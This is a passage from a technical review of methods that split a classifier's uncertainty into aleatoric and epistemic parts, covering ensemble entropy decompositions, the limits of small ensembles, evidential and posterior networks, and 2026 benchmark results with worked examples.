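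The left side is the total uncertainty for that label, and the two terms on the right are its aleatoric and epistemic parts, in that order. Summing each over the labels gives the figures for the input. For the two networks with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the total is 0.48, of which 0.30 is aleatoric and 0.18 epistemic. The total, aleatoric and epistemic figures are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the first row of the table, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.48 for the second, and 0.02, 0.02 and 0 for the third. As before, the second photograph is easy to catch and the third is impossible to catch.

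Both measures can be derived in the same way from a strictly proper loss, which is one whose expected value is lowest only when the reported probabilities are the true ones. The Bayes risk G(p) is the lowest expected loss possible when the true probabilities are p. The total uncertainty is G of the members' average probability vector, the aleatoric estimate is the average of G over the members' vectors, and the epistemic estimate is the total minus the aleatoric estimate. G is the entropy for the log loss and 1 − Σ p², the sum of the label-wise variances, for the Brier loss. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) generalises the entropy decomposition along these lines.

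Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive the same two terms and a third from an expected loss. This is the loss that the true probabilities would incur, on average, on labels drawn from the members' own probabilities. It is the sum of the aleatoric term, the epistemic term and a bias, which measures how far the ensemble's average is from the true probabilities. If all the members give (0.99, 0.01) for a familiar photograph whose true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), then under the log loss the aleatoric term is 0.056, the epistemic term is 0 and the bias is 0.637. The members' shared mistake appears only in the bias, which can't be computed without knowing the true probabilities.

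Variance can be small even when members strongly disagree about a rare label, which is a weakness when that label matters most. If one member in a hundred is certain of a label and the other 99 rule it out, the label's average probability is 0.01 and its variance is only 0.0099. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) divide each label's variance by twice its average probability, which gives 0.495 in this example. The sum over all labels approximates the mutual information. For the networks with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the sum is 0.19, while the exact mutual information is 0.205. The approximation gets worse as the members' predictions move further apart.

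Toure and Stephens tested their score on photographs of the retina, which a network graded for damage from diabetes. Their measure of selective risk counted dangerous cases that the network had accepted and graded as safe. Rejecting on the score for the dangerous grades gave 34.7% less selective risk than rejecting on mutual information, and 56.2% less than rejecting on variance. A score for only the dangerous grades has an obvious advantage on this measure, so the gain may come more from targeting the most harmful mistakes than from a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

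Both numbers can also be estimated without an ensemble. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) approximates the label-wise variance from one trained network. Its epistemic estimate is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how much the predicted probability would move if the parameters changed slightly. This assumes that the parameters are equally uncertain in every direction. On small artificial problems, the estimate's rank correlation with a sampling method that needs much more computation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. The aleatoric estimate for a label is p(1 − p), where p is the network's probability for that label. With two labels, this puts inputs in the same order as the largest label probability, so only the gradient adds new information for a rejection rule.

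### Gaussian logits

Another family of methods makes the split before the network computes probabilities. A network first produces a raw number for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. In the version that Kendall and Gal proposed, the network outputs a mean and a variance for every logit. The method then draws many sets of logits from the corresponding Gaussian distributions, applies softmax to each set and averages the results. *Towards Reducing Aleatoric Uncertainty for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2021) writes the step as

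z ~ N(m, s²), p = softmax(z),

and applies it to every pixel of a medical image.

A larger variance usually makes the averaged prediction less confident. If the logit for "cow" exceeds the logit for "camel" by 4, softmax gives "cow" a probability of 0.98. If the difference is equally likely to be 0 or 8, the mean difference is still 4, but the probabilities for "cow" are 0.5 and almost 1, which average to 0.75.

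In an ensemble of such networks, a logit's aleatoric variance is the average of the variances the networks output, and its epistemic variance is the variance of the means they output. These two add up to the total variance. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* warns that the parts no longer add up once softmax has turned the logits into probabilities and each part is expressed as an entropy. If both entropies start from the same mean logits, the "epistemic" entropy can be high even when the networks agree completely. For a photograph with equal mean logits for cow and camel, each entropy is 0.693 even if both variances are zero.

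Researchers also disagree about what the Gaussian represents. Kendall and Gal use it for aleatoric uncertainty. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) covers methods that use a Gaussian over logits as the second-order distribution, so its spread is epistemic. In practice, the order of averaging can determine which kind of uncertainty the Gaussian contributes to. One method in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues averages over the Gaussian for each of 30 dropout selections, then applies the entropy decomposition to the 30 resulting vectors. Each vector already includes the Gaussian's spread, so only differences between dropout selections count as epistemic. The medical-imaging paper averages predictions over dropout passes and treats the entropy of that average as epistemic uncertainty, while most other authors call this quantity total uncertainty. Two papers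 can therefore report different numbers as the "epistemic uncertainty" of the same network.

### Limits that the formula imposes

The entropy of a vector with K labels is at most log K. Since the two estimates add up to the total, their sum has the same limit. If every member gives all the labels equal probability, the aleatoric estimate reaches log K and the epistemic estimate must be zero. A badly blurred photograph of a screwdriver may well produce this result, although it is both ambiguous and novel. With two labels, if the aleatoric estimate is 0.6, the epistemic estimate can be at most 0.093. The limit matters less for a classifier with a thousand labels, where it is 6.9.

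Wimmer and colleagues consider the converse case, a model that has seen no data. Ideal measures would put both its epistemic and total uncertainty at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting one from the other gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the input is truly ambiguous. They conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

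Their paper also lists properties that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and checks mutual information against them. One is that complete ignorance should give the highest value. Suppose a model has no information about whether an image shows a "cow" or a "camel", and so treats every probability of "cow" between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Mutual information is only 28% of its maximum, while the aleatoric estimate is 72% of its maximum. Mutual information reaches its maximum when half the plausible models assign "cow" a probability of 1 and the other half assign "camel" a probability of 1. Wimmer and colleagues say it measures conflict more than ignorance, which seems right.

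Epistemic uncertainty should also stay the same when all the plausible probabilities move up or down by the same amount. Mutual information lacks this property. It is 3.9% of its maximum for probabilities spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, but 6.8% for probabilities spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. Label-wise variance has the property because it depends only on the width of the interval. But like mutual information, it is not highest when all probabilities are equally plausible. Its value for one label is then 1/12, compared with 1/4 when half the models are certain the label applies and half are certain it doesn't.

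A third objection, that spreading out the plausible probabilities around the same mean need not raise the mutual information, appears to be mistaken. Wimmer and colleagues state it, and Toure and Stephens repeat it, as do Grünefeld and colleagues. But the example in the proof compares two distributions with different means, 0.7 and 0.5. If the mean stays the same, the total uncertainty does too. Because the entropy curve is concave, spreading out the probabilities lowers the members' average entropy, so the mutual information has to rise.

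How much the valid objections matter for rejection depends on the loss. A shift from 3.9% to 6.8% could change the order in which a threshold rule rejects inputs. Alamri and colleagues answer that such differences are not defects, because each measure follows from a choice of loss. The log loss penalizes an error of a given size more when the probability is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5, and mutual information reflects this. This is a fair defence of mutual information for users whose loss is the log loss, but not for those who care about the number of wrong labels or expect the epistemic number to measure ignorance.

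A more practical problem, shown in experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, is that the aleatoric estimate depends on how much the model has learned. They trained ten-member ensembles on increasingly large shares of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and averaged the estimates over the same test photographs each time.

| Share of training data | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
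|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The figures are fractions of the maximum. The true ambiguity of the test photographs was the same in every row, yet the aleatoric estimate fell by 93%. The epistemic estimate, which more data should reduce, fell by 70% after first rising. If the last row is roughly correct, most of the "aleatoric" uncertainty in the first row came from lack of training.

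The split also depended on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them random polygons from neither class. With a deep ensemble, both estimates rose. With a Laplace approximation, which draws its members from a Gaussian around the parameters of one trained network, almost only the epistemic estimate rose, as one would hope for shapes outside both classes. But the Laplace approximation also put most of the uncertainty about nearly square rectangles into the epistemic part, although Wimmer and colleagues had expected the aleatoric part to rise for these. Total uncertainty rose for the polygons with both methods, so it was the more consistent signal.

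### What a small ensemble cannot express

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that having few members further restricts the estimates. With five networks and two labels, the aleatoric estimate is zero only if every network is completely certain. The networks can then all choose the same label, split four to one, or split three to two, so the epistemic estimate can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673. An infinite ensemble could split in any proportion and reach all the values in between.

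The gaps extend a little way beyond zero. For a given total, the aleatoric estimate is lowest when all but one of the N members are certain. If the remaining member gives one of two labels a probability of s, the aleatoric estimate is that member's entropy divided by N. A single two-way choice has an entropy of at most log 2, so the impossible combinations all lie where

aleatoric estimate ≤ log(2)/N.

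This limit is 0.139 for five members and 0.069 for ten.

Christensen and colleagues prove the shape of the boundary for two labels. If two members are both uncertain, shifting one slightly toward "cow" and the other equally toward "camel" leaves the ensemble's average prediction, and so its total uncertainty, unchanged. If the shift makes the two members differ more, their combined entropy falls because the entropy curve is concave. Repeating this leaves at most one uncertain member. For more than two labels, the result is a conjecture that their simulations support.

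The boundary matters most for confident predictions. Suppose that four of five networks give "cow" a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.99. The total uncertainty is 0.0144, the aleatoric estimate is 0.0112 and the epistemic estimate is 0.0032, or 22% of the total. No other set of five predictions with that total has a larger epistemic share. With ten networks, the largest possible share at the same total is 32%. When five networks give one of two labels an average probability above about 0.93, the aleatoric estimate is always larger than the epistemic one. Comparing the two estimates to decide whether such a prediction is "mainly aleatoric" will therefore always give the answer yes.

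Small ensembles underestimate disagreement for a second reason. If half the networks in a large trained population are certain of "cow" and half of "camel", the mutual information is 0.693. Two networks drawn at random agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, which gives 0.693. The average estimate is therefore 0.347, half the true value. Christensen and colleagues correct for this bias with the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each member left out in turn and uses the change to extrapolate to a larger ensemble. The correction is exact in this example but approximate in general, and it is least reliable when the ensemble is small or its predictions are close to certain.

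They checked the theory on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using either deep ensembles or dropout to produce the ensemble members. They removed the last three classes of each dataset from training and used them as novel inputs. The trained networks' estimates necessarily stayed within the predicted boundary. As the ensembles grew, the epistemic share of the total uncertainty rose and both estimates detected the novel classes better, but the entanglement between the two estimates showed no clear trend.

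### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Fellaji and Pennerath found that the networks in an ensemble often disagree less when they are larger. They had expected more disagreement, especially with little training data, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of simple networks with two hidden layers, varied the layer width and the number of training examples, and measured the average mutual information. On MNIST, wider networks disagreed less at every training set size. On CIFAR-10, mutual information was low for wide networks trained on little data, where they had expected a peak. They call this low region the epistemic uncertainty hole. The wider networks were no less accurate, so overfitting does not explain it.

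A more modern image classifier behaved similarly in part. Disagreement among ten ResNet18 networks rose as the training set grew to about a thousand CIFAR-10 photographs, then fell with more data. With the smallest training sets, mutual information was about the same for correct and incorrect predictions, so it was useless for rejecting errors.

Fellaji and Pennerath then tried to detect novel inputs from the mutual information of the simple networks. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the novel inputs were photographs of house numbers. The AUROC fell below 0.5 in two regions, wide networks with little data and narrow networks with a lot of data, so the novel inputs there tended to have lower epistemic uncertainty than the familiar ones. The first region matches the hole, but Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for the second. Detection worked well for wide networks with a lot of data,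 which is closer to how engineers train classifiers now. The failures show that using a large network does not guarantee a higher epistemic estimate on novel inputs, but they are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a current system.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers an explanation based on averaging. Suppose each member of an ensemble is itself a group of networks and outputs their average. As these groups grow, their averages become more alike, until the groups agree even if the networks inside them do not. If half of all networks give "cow" 0.99 and half give it 0.01, we can calculate the estimates for many randomly formed groups.

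| Networks in each group | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.375 | 0.319 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.551 | 0.142 |

The networks still disagree, but their disagreement is now inside the groups, where the formula counts it as aleatoric. The total is unchanged, so a rule that rejects on the total would make the same decisions in every row. A rule that relied on the epistemic estimate would need a new threshold for each row and would eventually be unable to distinguish between inputs.

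Kirsch observed the effect with 24 real networks trained on CIFAR-10. He divided the networks into 24 groups of one, 12 groups of two and so on, up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them shrank and became slightly less useful for distinguishing house numbers from photographs like those in the training data. He considers this drop in performance large enough to cancel a leading method's advantage over a simple baseline.

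Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a single large network. A wide layer adds up the contributions of many units, which may act like a built-in ensemble, and several such networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. He finds support in the theory of infinitely wide networks, arguing that under certain training conditions they all converge to the same function whatever their starting point, and so cannot disagree. He calls the link between this theory and the built-in ensemble speculative.

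To look for hidden disagreement, Kirsch searched inside one wide network trained on MNIST for ten smaller networks, selecting different subsets of its weights that each stayed accurate on the training data. These ten networks recovered much of the mutual information of a real ensemble, which fits the idea that a wide network contains diverse parts. But their total entropy detected novel inputs less well than the original network's entropy. Kirsch also tried a simpler method on large pretrained image classifiers, treating different regions of each photograph as separate ensemble members, and described the results as mixed. He accepts that neither experiment proves his explanation.

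Christensen and colleagues' boundary is another partial cause, though they say it is not the only one. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, and the boundary limits the epistemic share of a confident prediction. This explains some of the fall in the share, but not why the hole appears with little data, when the networks' predictions are less confident.

A smaller epistemic estimate is not necessarily worse, since a user can lower the threshold. When Kirsch widened simple networks on MNIST, mutual information fell on both familiar digits and pictures of clothing, but its AUROC for separating them rose slightly. Christensen and colleagues compared networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters and also found that accuracy and novelty detection improved as the epistemic share fell, to about 20% of the total for the largest networks. Yet in many of these runs the aleatoric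 estimate detected the unseen classes better than the epistemic estimate did, contrary to what the proposal to use separate estimates assumes.

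## Evidential networks, which produce both numbers in one pass

Evidential networks avoid the extra computation of training and running an ensemble. A single network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. A formula then converts those parameters into estimates of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) describes this as emulating an ensemble without sampling.

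A Dirichlet distribution over K labels has one positive parameter for each label, α₁ to α_K, which sum to S. The average probability of label k is α_k/S, so the ratios between the parameters determine the prediction. S determines how tightly the plausible probability vectors cluster around that prediction.

We can read the parameters as counts. We start with a parameter of 1 for each label, which makes all probability vectors equally plausible. If we then see 49 cows and 49 camels among photographs blurred in the same way, Bayes' rule adds each count to its parameter and gives (50, 50). The 98 observations are the evidence. Both (50, 50) and (1, 1) predict "cow" with probability 0.5, but only with (50, 50) do we have evidence that the two labels are about equally likely.

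An ordinary classifier cannot express this difference. Its softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum, so we could treat the exponentials as Dirichlet parameters. But Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that multiplying all the exponentials by the same factor leaves the prediction unchanged. Ordinary training therefore fixes their ratios but leaves S undetermined. Every evidential method must add something to determine S, and the methods differ mainly in what they add.

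### Calculating the two numbers

The entropy decomposition applies as before, with a Dirichlet distribution in place of the ensemble's members. The aleatoric estimate is then

Σ (α_k/S) [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function. If the parameters are whole numbers, the bracket is just 1/(α_k + 1) + 1/(α_k + 2) + … + 1/S. For (1, 1) it is 1/2. For (50, 50) it is 1/51 + 1/52 + … + 1/100, or 0.688.

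| Parameters | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | K/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 1 |
| 41 for one label, 1 for nine others | 0.867 | 0.791 | 0.076 | 0.2 |
| 1 for each of ten labels | 2.303 | 1.929 | 0.374 | 1 |

The last column shows a simpler measure of novelty, often called vacuity, which depends only on the total evidence. It equals 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

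When there is no evidence for any label, the epistemic estimate is only 16% of the total with ten labels and 6% with a thousand. It never exceeds 0.423, however many labels there are. A system that explained rejections by comparing the two estimates would therefore describe such an input as "mainly aleatoric", a problem that vacuity does not have.

The two measures nevertheless rank inputs in almost the same order. The variance of a label under a Dirichlet distribution is p(1 − p)/(S + 1), where p is the label's average probability. With this variance, Toure and Stephens's approximation to the mutual information is (K − 1)/(2(S + 1)), which depends on S but not on the predicted probabilities. Replacing mutual information with vacuity therefore changes the threshold a user needs much more than it changes which inputs a rule rejects as novel.

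### Prior networks learn from novel examples

Malinin and Gales (2018) determine S by giving the network a target distribution for each training input. For a familiar photograph, the target is a Dirichlet concentrated near certainty in the correct label, with a large S that the engineers choose. For a novel input, the target is the flat Dirichlet, whose parameters all equal 1. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the network's output, summed over both kinds of input.

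This method needs novel examples in training. Engineers can generate them at the edge of the familiar data or take them from another dataset. The network learns to assign little evidence to those examples, but it isn't guaranteed to do the same for other novel inputs.

Malinin and Gales tested every measure on both novelty detection and error detection. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, their network had an AUROC of 0.98 for detecting novelty, against 0.90 to 0.91 for an ordinary network. Both networks had an AUROC of 0.92 for detecting errors. The choice of measure hardly mattered for novelty. For errors, the largest label probability was the best measure, though only narrowly by AUROC.

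A harder test added strong noise to handwritten digits in training and testing, which made the familiar inputs ambiguous, and used characters from other alphabets as novel inputs. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.22, so it usually ranked the familiar digits as more novel than the unfamiliar characters. Differential entropy, which is highest when a distribution covers all probability vectors evenly, had an AUROC of 0.998.

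A calculation with two labels suggests why. Suppose blurred photographs of one kind are labelled "cow" half the time, with target Dirichlet parameters (99, 1), and "camel" the other half, with target (1, 99). The network has to fit both targets with one Dirichlet distribution, and the loss is lowest when its parameters are about (0.21, 0.21). Parameters this far below 1 put most of the weight on probability vectors near (1, 0) or (0, 1). The mutual information is 0.46, more than twice the 0.193 of the flat distribution that the network learns for novel inputs. Total evidence, S, would also rank the two inputs in the wrong order, because it is 0.42 for the familiar photograph and 2 for the novel one. Differential entropy ranks them correctly because it is highest for the flat distribution.

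The 2019 paper reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence. The best compromise between (99, 1) and (1, 99) is then their average, (50, 50), which is what we want for a familiar coin flip. But the engineers set the total of 100 when they chose the targets. It would be the same after ten photographs of this kind or a million, so it does not measure how much the network has learned.

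Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, argue that no set of examples can represent everything outside the training data. They trained the reversed version on handwritten digits, with random noise as the novel examples, and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), a ranking measure whose best value is 1. With total evidence as the score, the network reached only 0.54 on Japanese characters and 0.72 on pictures of clothing. When they used the clothing pictures as the novel examples instead of noise, it detected clothing perfectly and Japanese characters at 0.78. Its AUPR was 0.09 on Japanese characters with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, which should be an easy case.

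### Evidential deep learning penalises misleading evidence

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) trains a network only on familiar inputs. It replaces softmax with a function that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each label, then adds 1 to each amount to get the Dirichlet parameters. Every parameter is therefore at least 1, which rules out the (0.21, 0.21) solution. Evidence of 40 for one of ten labels and none for the others gives the third row of the table, with a vacuity of 0.2.

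The first part of their loss, for one training example, is

Σ [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)],

where y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and p_k is the average probability α_k/S. The first term is the prediction error and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. The second part of the loss is a penalty on misleading evidence. It resets the correct label's parameter to 1 and measures the divergence of what remains from the flat distribution, so only evidence for wrong labels counts. Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because a full penalty from the start could push the network into giving no evidence for inputs that it might later learn to classify.

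No part of this loss involves novel inputs. The network learns to withhold evidence from familiar inputs that it cannot classify, and the method relies on novel inputs producing the same response. This creates a difficulty for the proposal to separate the two uncertainties, as we can see by working out the loss for a familiar coin flip. If half the photographs of some kind show cows and half show camels, the best parameters are equal by symmetry. With both set to a and the penalty at full weight, the average loss is

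1/2 + 1/(2(2a + 1)) + ln a − 1 + 1/a.

It is lowest when a is about 1.12, giving evidence of 0.12 for each label and a vacuity of 0.89. This would still be the best output even if the network were trained on a million such photographs. A novel input with no evidence has a vacuity of 1, so vacuity barely separates it from a very familiar but ambiguous one.

Sensoy and colleagues tested vacuity as a way to detect errors, not novel inputs. They showed that accuracy on familiar inputs rises as the system rejects more predictions with high vacuity. For novel inputs, they used letters shown to a digit classifier and five CIFAR-10 classes left out of training. On these they measured the entropy of the average prediction instead, so that they could compare their method with others. Their network had higher entropy than the alternatives, which supports using total uncertainty, rather than vacuity,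 to detect novelty.

### Posterior networks count nearby training examples

Charpentier and colleagues also use no novel examples, but they compute the evidence from an estimate of how common an input is. An encoder network first maps the input to a point in a space with a few dimensions. For each label, a normalizing flow (a flexible model of a probability density) then estimates how densely the training examples with that label are packed around the point. The evidence for the label is this density multiplied by the number of training examples with that label, and the Dirichlet parameter is again the evidence plus 1.

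Suppose there are 1,000 training photographs of each animal. A clear photograph of a cow lies where the density is 0.1 for cows and zero for camels, so its parameters are (101, 1). A blurred photograph of an animal lies where both densities are 0.05, so it gets (51, 51). If the screwdriver lies far from both groups, it gets (1, 1). A density must integrate to one over the whole space, so raising it around the training examples lowers it elsewhere. This constraint should produce low evidence on novel inputs, and it requires no examples of them.

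However, the evidence depends on the encoder. If the encoder places the screwdriver among the cows, the screwdriver gets as much evidence as a cow. The evidence is also not a literal count of photographs, because density depends on the scale of the space. Halving every coordinate in a six-dimensional space multiplies every density, and so the evidence, by 64, although the data have not changed.

On the digit classifier described above, the posterior network's evidence scored 0.95 for detecting Japanese characters, 0.97 for clothing, and 1.00 for wrongly scaled versions of both. Charpentier and colleagues also compared total evidence with the largest average label probability, which they call the aleatoric score. The results differ between datasets.

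| Familiar data and network | Novel data | Label probability | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of 49 measurements | two unseen classes | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | house numbers | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | house numbers | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | house numbers | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The figures are again AUPR. For photographs, the largest label probability, supposedly the aleatoric score, detected novelty better than the evidence count with all three networks. This is plausible because the label probability responds to both kinds of uncertainty. When evidence disappears, the average prediction flattens and the largest label probability falls. The evidence count was clearly better in the first row, and also better for wrongly scaled house numbers with VGG16 (0.99 against 0.91). The label probability was slightly better at ranking correct predictions above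 errors in every row.

Without the density estimate, detection of the unseen classes in the measurement data fell from 0.89 to 0.31. Accuracy also fell, from 98% to 55%, so this test is less informative about how much the density estimate itself contributes to detection.

### Why labels alone do not determine the evidence

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, object to learning a second-order distribution by minimising a loss on labels. They argue that such a loss cannot determine the right amount of epistemic uncertainty, because a training photograph comes with one label, without the true label probabilities or a record of how uncertain a learner should be about them.

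One of the losses that Sensoy and colleagues considered scores only the average prediction. The distributions (50, 50) and (1, 1) have the same average, so they incur the same loss on every label, and no amount of data can favour one over the other.

The others compute the loss for each probability vector in the distribution and then average. If the loss is strictly proper, the vector of observed label frequencies has the lowest loss on those labels. Giving weight to any other vector raises the average, so the best distribution puts all its weight on the frequency vector and has zero epistemic uncertainty, regardless of the number of examples. The first kind of loss, by contrast, leaves the spread undetermined.

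Adding a penalty that favours spread gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the penalty's weight. In the familiar coin flip above, a weight of 1 gave parameters of (1.12, 1.12) and a vacuity of 0.89. With a weight of 0.01, the best parameters are about (25, 25) and the vacuity is 0.04, even though the photographs and labels are the same. Bengs and colleagues argue more generally that most methods have settings that directly affect the amount of epistemic uncertainty, which makes its measurement largely arbitrary. They add that a more flexible model also has more epistemic uncertainty.

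The loss for posterior networks includes an entropy term that rewards spread, to which Charpentier and colleagues gave a weight of 0.00001. If the Dirichlet parameters could take any value, this loss would be lowest with evidence of 100,000 (1 divided by the weight) at every familiar input, however many examples the network had seen. But the evidence has to come from a normalised density. Charpentier and colleagues found that changing the weight made little difference, which suggests that the density, rather than the loss, limits the evidence. Using a density partly answers the objection, because it gives the evidence a source other than the labels, but it also turns epistemic uncertainty into a measure of rarity, with the weaknesses of such measures.

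Another method, distribution distillation, supplies the missing information by first training an ensemble and then training one network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits the members' probability vectors. Each input now comes with several vectors, so the network can learn their spread. The distilled network can be no better than the ensemble and may be worse. On the measurement data, Charpentier and colleagues recorded an AUPR of 0.31 for the distilled network's evidence and 0.51 for the disagreement within an ensemble.

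Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, acknowledge the objection and cite Jürgens and colleagues (2024) and Shen and colleagues (2024) as also raising it. Their method, MoDEX, still learns from single labels but imposes more structure. The network outputs one Dirichlet distribution for each label and a set of weights for mixing them. All the distributions share the same basic evidence, and each adds extra evidence for its own label. The epistemic estimate is the variance of the mixture, which comes partly from the spread within each distribution and partly from differences between them.

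This structure does not remove the ambiguity. In the coin-flip example, suppose the two distributions have equal weight. If the shared parameters are (1, 1) and each distribution adds 98 for its own label, they give nearly opposite predictions and the epistemic estimate is 0.48. If the shared parameters are (100, 100) and each adds 1, the estimate is 0.0025. All three terms of Yoon and Kim's loss are identical in the two cases, because they depend on the average prediction, the mixing weights and the differences between the extra amounts, which do not change. A real network has to fit many inputs with the same parameters, so its design and training will lead it to one of these solutions, but the labels on such photographs do not determine which is right.

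The objection is serious for a rejection rule but not decisive, because a method with arbitrary absolute values could still rank novel inputs correctly. Determining whether it does requires experiments.

### Results from 2026

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on both tasks in the benchmark that accompanies their software package, *probly*. For errors, they measured the average accuracy on accepted inputs as the share rejected increased. For novelty, they measured AUROC on datasets very different from the training data.

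| Method | Errors, ImageNet | Novelty, ImageNet | Errors, CIFAR-10 | Novelty, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.928 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.887 |

Both evidential methods did worse than an ordinary network in every column. The gap was small on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the posterior network was only slightly better than chance at detecting novelty. The settings may explain some of these results. Hofman and colleagues used a penalty weight of 1 for evidential deep learning on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, the same two weights that gave very different evidence in the coin-flip example. They also gave the posterior network's encoder 16 dimensions for ImageNet's thousand classes, and Charpentier and colleagues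 had found that too many dimensions harm the method.

The benchmark's third task tests the definition of epistemic uncertainty more directly. If the estimate shows where more data would help, labelling the inputs with the highest estimates should improve a classifier faster than labelling inputs at random. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy over successive rounds of labelling was 0.794 for an ordinary network with randomly chosen inputs, 0.795 for a posterior network that used its epistemic estimate, and 0.622 for evidential deep learning. Evidential deep learning may have scored lower partly because its classifier learns badly from few examples, but neither result suggests that the evidence count showed where more data would help.

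Yoon and Kim report better results for newer evidential methods. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, MoDEX detected novel inputs with an AUPR of 0.92, against 0.82 for the original evidential method. With CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, the figures were 0.78 and 0.56. They took the figures for the older methods from earlier papers and did not include a deep ensemble in the comparison.

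Their scores for error detection are harder to interpret. These AUPR scores use correct predictions as the positive class, so ranking inputs at random gives an AUPR equal to the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, MoDEX had an AUPR of 0.96 and an accuracy of 76%, while the original method had an AUPR of 0.91 and an accuracy of 46%. Random ranking would have put MoDEX ahead by 0.30, so its actual lead of 0.05 does not show that its uncertainty estimate is better at picking out errors.

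Both comparisons test each signal only on its own task. Hofman and colleagues use total uncertainty to reject errors (for posterior networks, they use the largest average label probability) and the epistemic estimate to detect novelty. Yoon and Kim also use the epistemic estimate for novelty, but for errors they use what they call aleatoric uncertainty. This is the entropy of the average prediction, which is total uncertainty in the decomposition used here. Even if each signal scores high on its own task, one of them could still be better at both, as label probability was for posterior networks on CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

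## How strongly the two estimates are correlated, and what that shows

A second estimate adds nothing to a rejection rule if it ranks inputs in the same order as the first. Mucsányi and colleagues tested how close current methods come to producing identical rankings. They reimplemented nineteen methods for estimating uncertainty and compared them on thirteen tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so they can supply both estimates. They include deep ensembles of five networks, dropout, the Laplace approximation, evidential deep learning and posterior networks. The other seven output a single score. For a fair comparison, all methods used the same kind of network for each dataset. For ImageNet this was a ResNet-50 that started from pretrained parameters, and for CIFAR-10 it was a wide residual network trained from scratch.

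The entropy decomposition gave an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate for each test photograph under each of the twelve methods. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for every method except the shallow ensemble, which also had the lowest correlation on ImageNet. A shallow ensemble saves computation by giving one network several output layers and treating each as a member of the ensemble.

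For evidential deep learning on CIFAR-10, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.9993, which the Dirichlet formulas may explain. In the earlier example, with 40 units of evidence for one of ten labels and none for the others, the aleatoric estimate was 0.79 and the epistemic estimate was 0.08. With 400 units, they would be 0.14 and 0.01. When all the evidence is for one label, the amount of evidence determines both estimates. More evidence lowers both, apart from a tiny initial rise in the aleatoric estimate, so they rank such inputs almost identically.

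A second decomposition gave similar correlations, so the result did not depend on the entropy formula. Mucsányi and colleagues also repeated the calculation with artificially damaged photographs, which should raise epistemic uncertainty and so weaken the correlation. The correlations fell only slightly on ImageNet and did not fall on CIFAR-10, where the shallow ensemble's rose.

### How well the estimates did their own tasks

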